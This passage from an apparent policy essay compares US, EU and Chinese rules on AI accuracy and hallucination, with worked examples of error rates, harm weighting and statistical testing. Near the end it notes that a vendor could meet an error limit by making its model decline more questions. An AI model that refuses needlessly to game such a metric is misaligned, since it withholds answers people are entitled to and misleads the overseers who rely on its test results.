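Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an inaccurate model are "pretty harsh". Hickok replies that the administration has not imposed such penalties. For example, government use of xAI's model Grok kept growing after civil society groups complained that it had repeated Holocaust denial talking points. Harsh penalties are unlikely to deter vendors if no independent body measures whether they have broken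 the rule.

GSA's final clause comes closer to answering the criticism, because it lets the government run its own automated tests of a model's truthfulness and suspend the model at any time. But other critics worry about this power. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and three other groups objected that the June draft did not explain how developers should implement or measure concepts such as "historical accuracy" and "objectivity". If the government chose both what these terms mean and how to test for them, it could fail a model for political reasons.

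GSA then removed most references to the unbiased AI principles. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, told FedScoop that the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording still left officials a little room to pressure a vendor.

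Testing can be independent and still protected from political misuse if the government keeps only the questions secret, to prevent leaks. A vendor whose model fails needs to know how the government marked it, but the March draft would have allowed the government to withhold everything. In a fairer test, the government would publish the subjects, marking rules, sample questions and the grader's error rate, and let an outside specialist recheck disputed answers. It would also test only facts that people of any party can look up, such as whether a cited article exists.

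### European rules

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. The duty protects individuals, so an organisation cannot defend itself against a complaint about one person's data by showing that its average error rate is low.

In March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority about an answer from ChatGPT. When a Norwegian man asked the chatbot who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his children and gone to prison for it. The crime was invented, but the answer also included true details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb argued that a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not satisfy the duty of accuracy. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT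 could search the web for information about people and had stopped repeating the story, but noyb objected that the false data might remain inside the model.

To check a correction like this, a tester would have to ask about the man many times in different words, because a model can give a different answer each time. If the false story still appeared in one answer in 500, a tester who asked 100 times would have an 82 per cent chance of never seeing it. Even 1,500 answers without the story would show only that the rate was probably below 0.2 per cent, not what remained in the model's weights.

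The GDPR would also be relevant if a chatbot credited a living scholar with an article the scholar never wrote. It would not help if the chatbot had also invented the scholar, because there would be no person to protect.

The EU's AI Act sets a separate accuracy duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help officials decide who gets public benefits. These systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions must state that level and the metrics used to assess it. EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

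Stating a level of accuracy will help buyers only if all developers divide their errors by the same total. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include drafting a policy paper with a general chatbot, so the duty would not have covered a draft like South Africa's.

In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Its safety chapter, which applies only to the most powerful models, lists a tendency to hallucinate among the traits that developers should consider when they look for large-scale risks. The chapter sets no maximum hallucination rate, and a developer could comply by considering the problem and concluding that it did not create such a risk.

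### China's sampled pass rate

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to take effective steps to make their output more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft would have required that output to be true and accurate, which no provider could have guaranteed.

Under the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, testers sample at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90 per cent must be free of 31 listed risks. Most of these risks concern banned political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and the rights of other people. Inaccuracy counts only for services with special safety needs, such as medical information, and only if the content seriously contradicts scientific common sense or mainstream understanding, so an answer that cites an invented article in a philosophy journal would pass.

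Combining all the risks in one rate weakens the test further. If 40 of the 1,000 sampled questions concerned accuracy, a medical chatbot could get all of them wrong and still score 96 per cent. China's standard has a numerical threshold, which the American and European rules lack, but a passing score is very weak evidence that a service does not fabricate.

### From official phrases to measures

The table matches the main phrases with the tests that come closest to them.

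| Official phrase | Closest measure | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Truthful" (M-26-04) | Factuality, as the share of answers that are false | How many false answers are acceptable |
| "Acknowledge uncertainty" (M-26-04) | Abstention and calibration, plus questions on which sources disagree | How many useful answers the agency will give up for more caution |
| "Traceability" (GSA's March draft) | Citation support, as the share of sentences that the cited pages fully support | Whether the cited page is itself right |
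| Safeguards against "fabricated content" (Department of Energy) | The rate of invented details with and without the safeguard | Whether the remaining rate is low enough |
| Accurate personal data (GDPR) | Repeated questions about one person, before and after a correction | What the model still stores |
| "Appropriate level of accuracy" (AI Act) | The error rate for the intended use | Which rate to use and what is appropriate |
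| "Public trust" (title of M-26-04) | No test of a model | Whether people trust the agency, and whether they have good reason to |

A survey can measure public trust, but people may trust an agency that publishes fabrications if nobody has found them yet. An audit of the agency's documents would be better evidence of whether it deserves that trust. Neither result would be strong evidence of the model's accuracy, because the number of errors an agency publishes also depends on how carefully its staff check the model's output.

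### From an error rate to harm

An error rate of 0.5 per cent sounds low, but a benefits chatbot that gives 2 million answers a year at that rate gives 10,000 false ones. The harm depends on how serious each error is, how likely someone is to catch it in time, and how much of the damage a later correction can undo:

expected harm per error = severity × (1 − chance of catching it) × share of harm that remains after correction

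Suppose that an agency gives wrong opening hours a severity of 1 and compares other errors with that. Its estimates might be:

| Error | Severity | Chance of catching it | Harm left after correction | Expected harm per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong opening hours | 1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2 |
| Wrong benefit amount | 20 | 50% | 25% | 2.5 |
| Invented appeal deadline | 200 | 10% | 80% | 144 |

An invented deadline scores so high because a claimant has no reason to doubt it and may lose the right to appeal before finding out. A wrong amount is easier to correct because the agency can pay the difference.

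Now suppose that the agency is choosing between two systems. System X has an error rate of 0.5 per cent and System Y has one of 0.8 per cent, but they make different kinds of error:

| Error | X: errors a year | X: expected harm | Y: errors a year | Y: expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong opening hours | 8,500 | 1,700 | 14,500 | 2,900 |
| Wrong benefit amount | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,400 | 3,500 |
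| Invented appeal deadline | 500 | 72,000 | 100 | 14,400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 76,200 | 16,000 | 20,800 |

System Y makes 60 per cent more errors but does about 27 per cent as much harm. The severity scores are judgements, and officials and claimants may well disagree about them. The ranking in this example hardly depends on the exact scores, because Y remains the better choice as long as an invented deadline counts as more than about eight times as bad as wrong opening hours.

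The agency would need far fewer test answers if it tested deadline questions separately. Invented deadlines make up only 0.025 per cent of X's answers, so showing that a system's rate is below that would take about 12,000 answers without such an error. But if one question in 20 is about a deadline, X gets 0.5 per cent of those questions wrong, and showing that a system does better than that would take about 600 correct answers to deadline questions.

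### A single legal threshold

A single maximum error rate set by law would solve some of the problems with current rules. Vendors would know what they had to achieve and could not choose the most flattering measure. Officials could not use a word like "objectivity" to reject a model for its politics. Small agencies, which may have nobody able to set a sensible threshold, would not need to set their own. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, as the legal alcohol limit for drivers is, but police can enforce that limit far more easily than a duty to drive reasonably sober.

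The main drawback is that a limit can favour the more harmful system. In the example of the two systems, a limit of 0.6 per cent would admit System X and exclude System Y, although X does nearly four times as much harm. A vendor could also meet the limit by making its model decline more questions. Adding a maximum refusal rate would prevent that, but the right balance between errors and refusals depends on how the model is used.

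A legal limit would also have to allow for chance. Suppose the limit is 0.5 per cent and a model passes if it gets no more than five of 1,000 questions wrong. A model with a true error rate of 0.4 per cent would fail about a fifth of the time, and one with a rate of 0.8 per cent would pass about a fifth of the time. With 10,000 questions and a maximum of 50 errors, the better model would fail only about 5 per cent of the time and the worse one would almost never pass. Few agencies could write and mark that many questions, so a central body would have to run the test, probably on questions unlike those that any one agency's staff ask.

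These objections are strong enough to rule out a single maximum error rate for all government uses. The law could instead standardise measurement by defining the error rate, requiring a minimum number of test questions and making agencies publish the results alongside the refusal rate. Each agency would then set and justify its own limit for each use.

Published reference lists are the exception, and the limit for them should be zero nonexistent sources. Agency staff can open every source before publication, so the agency does not need to estimate a rate from a sample to comply.
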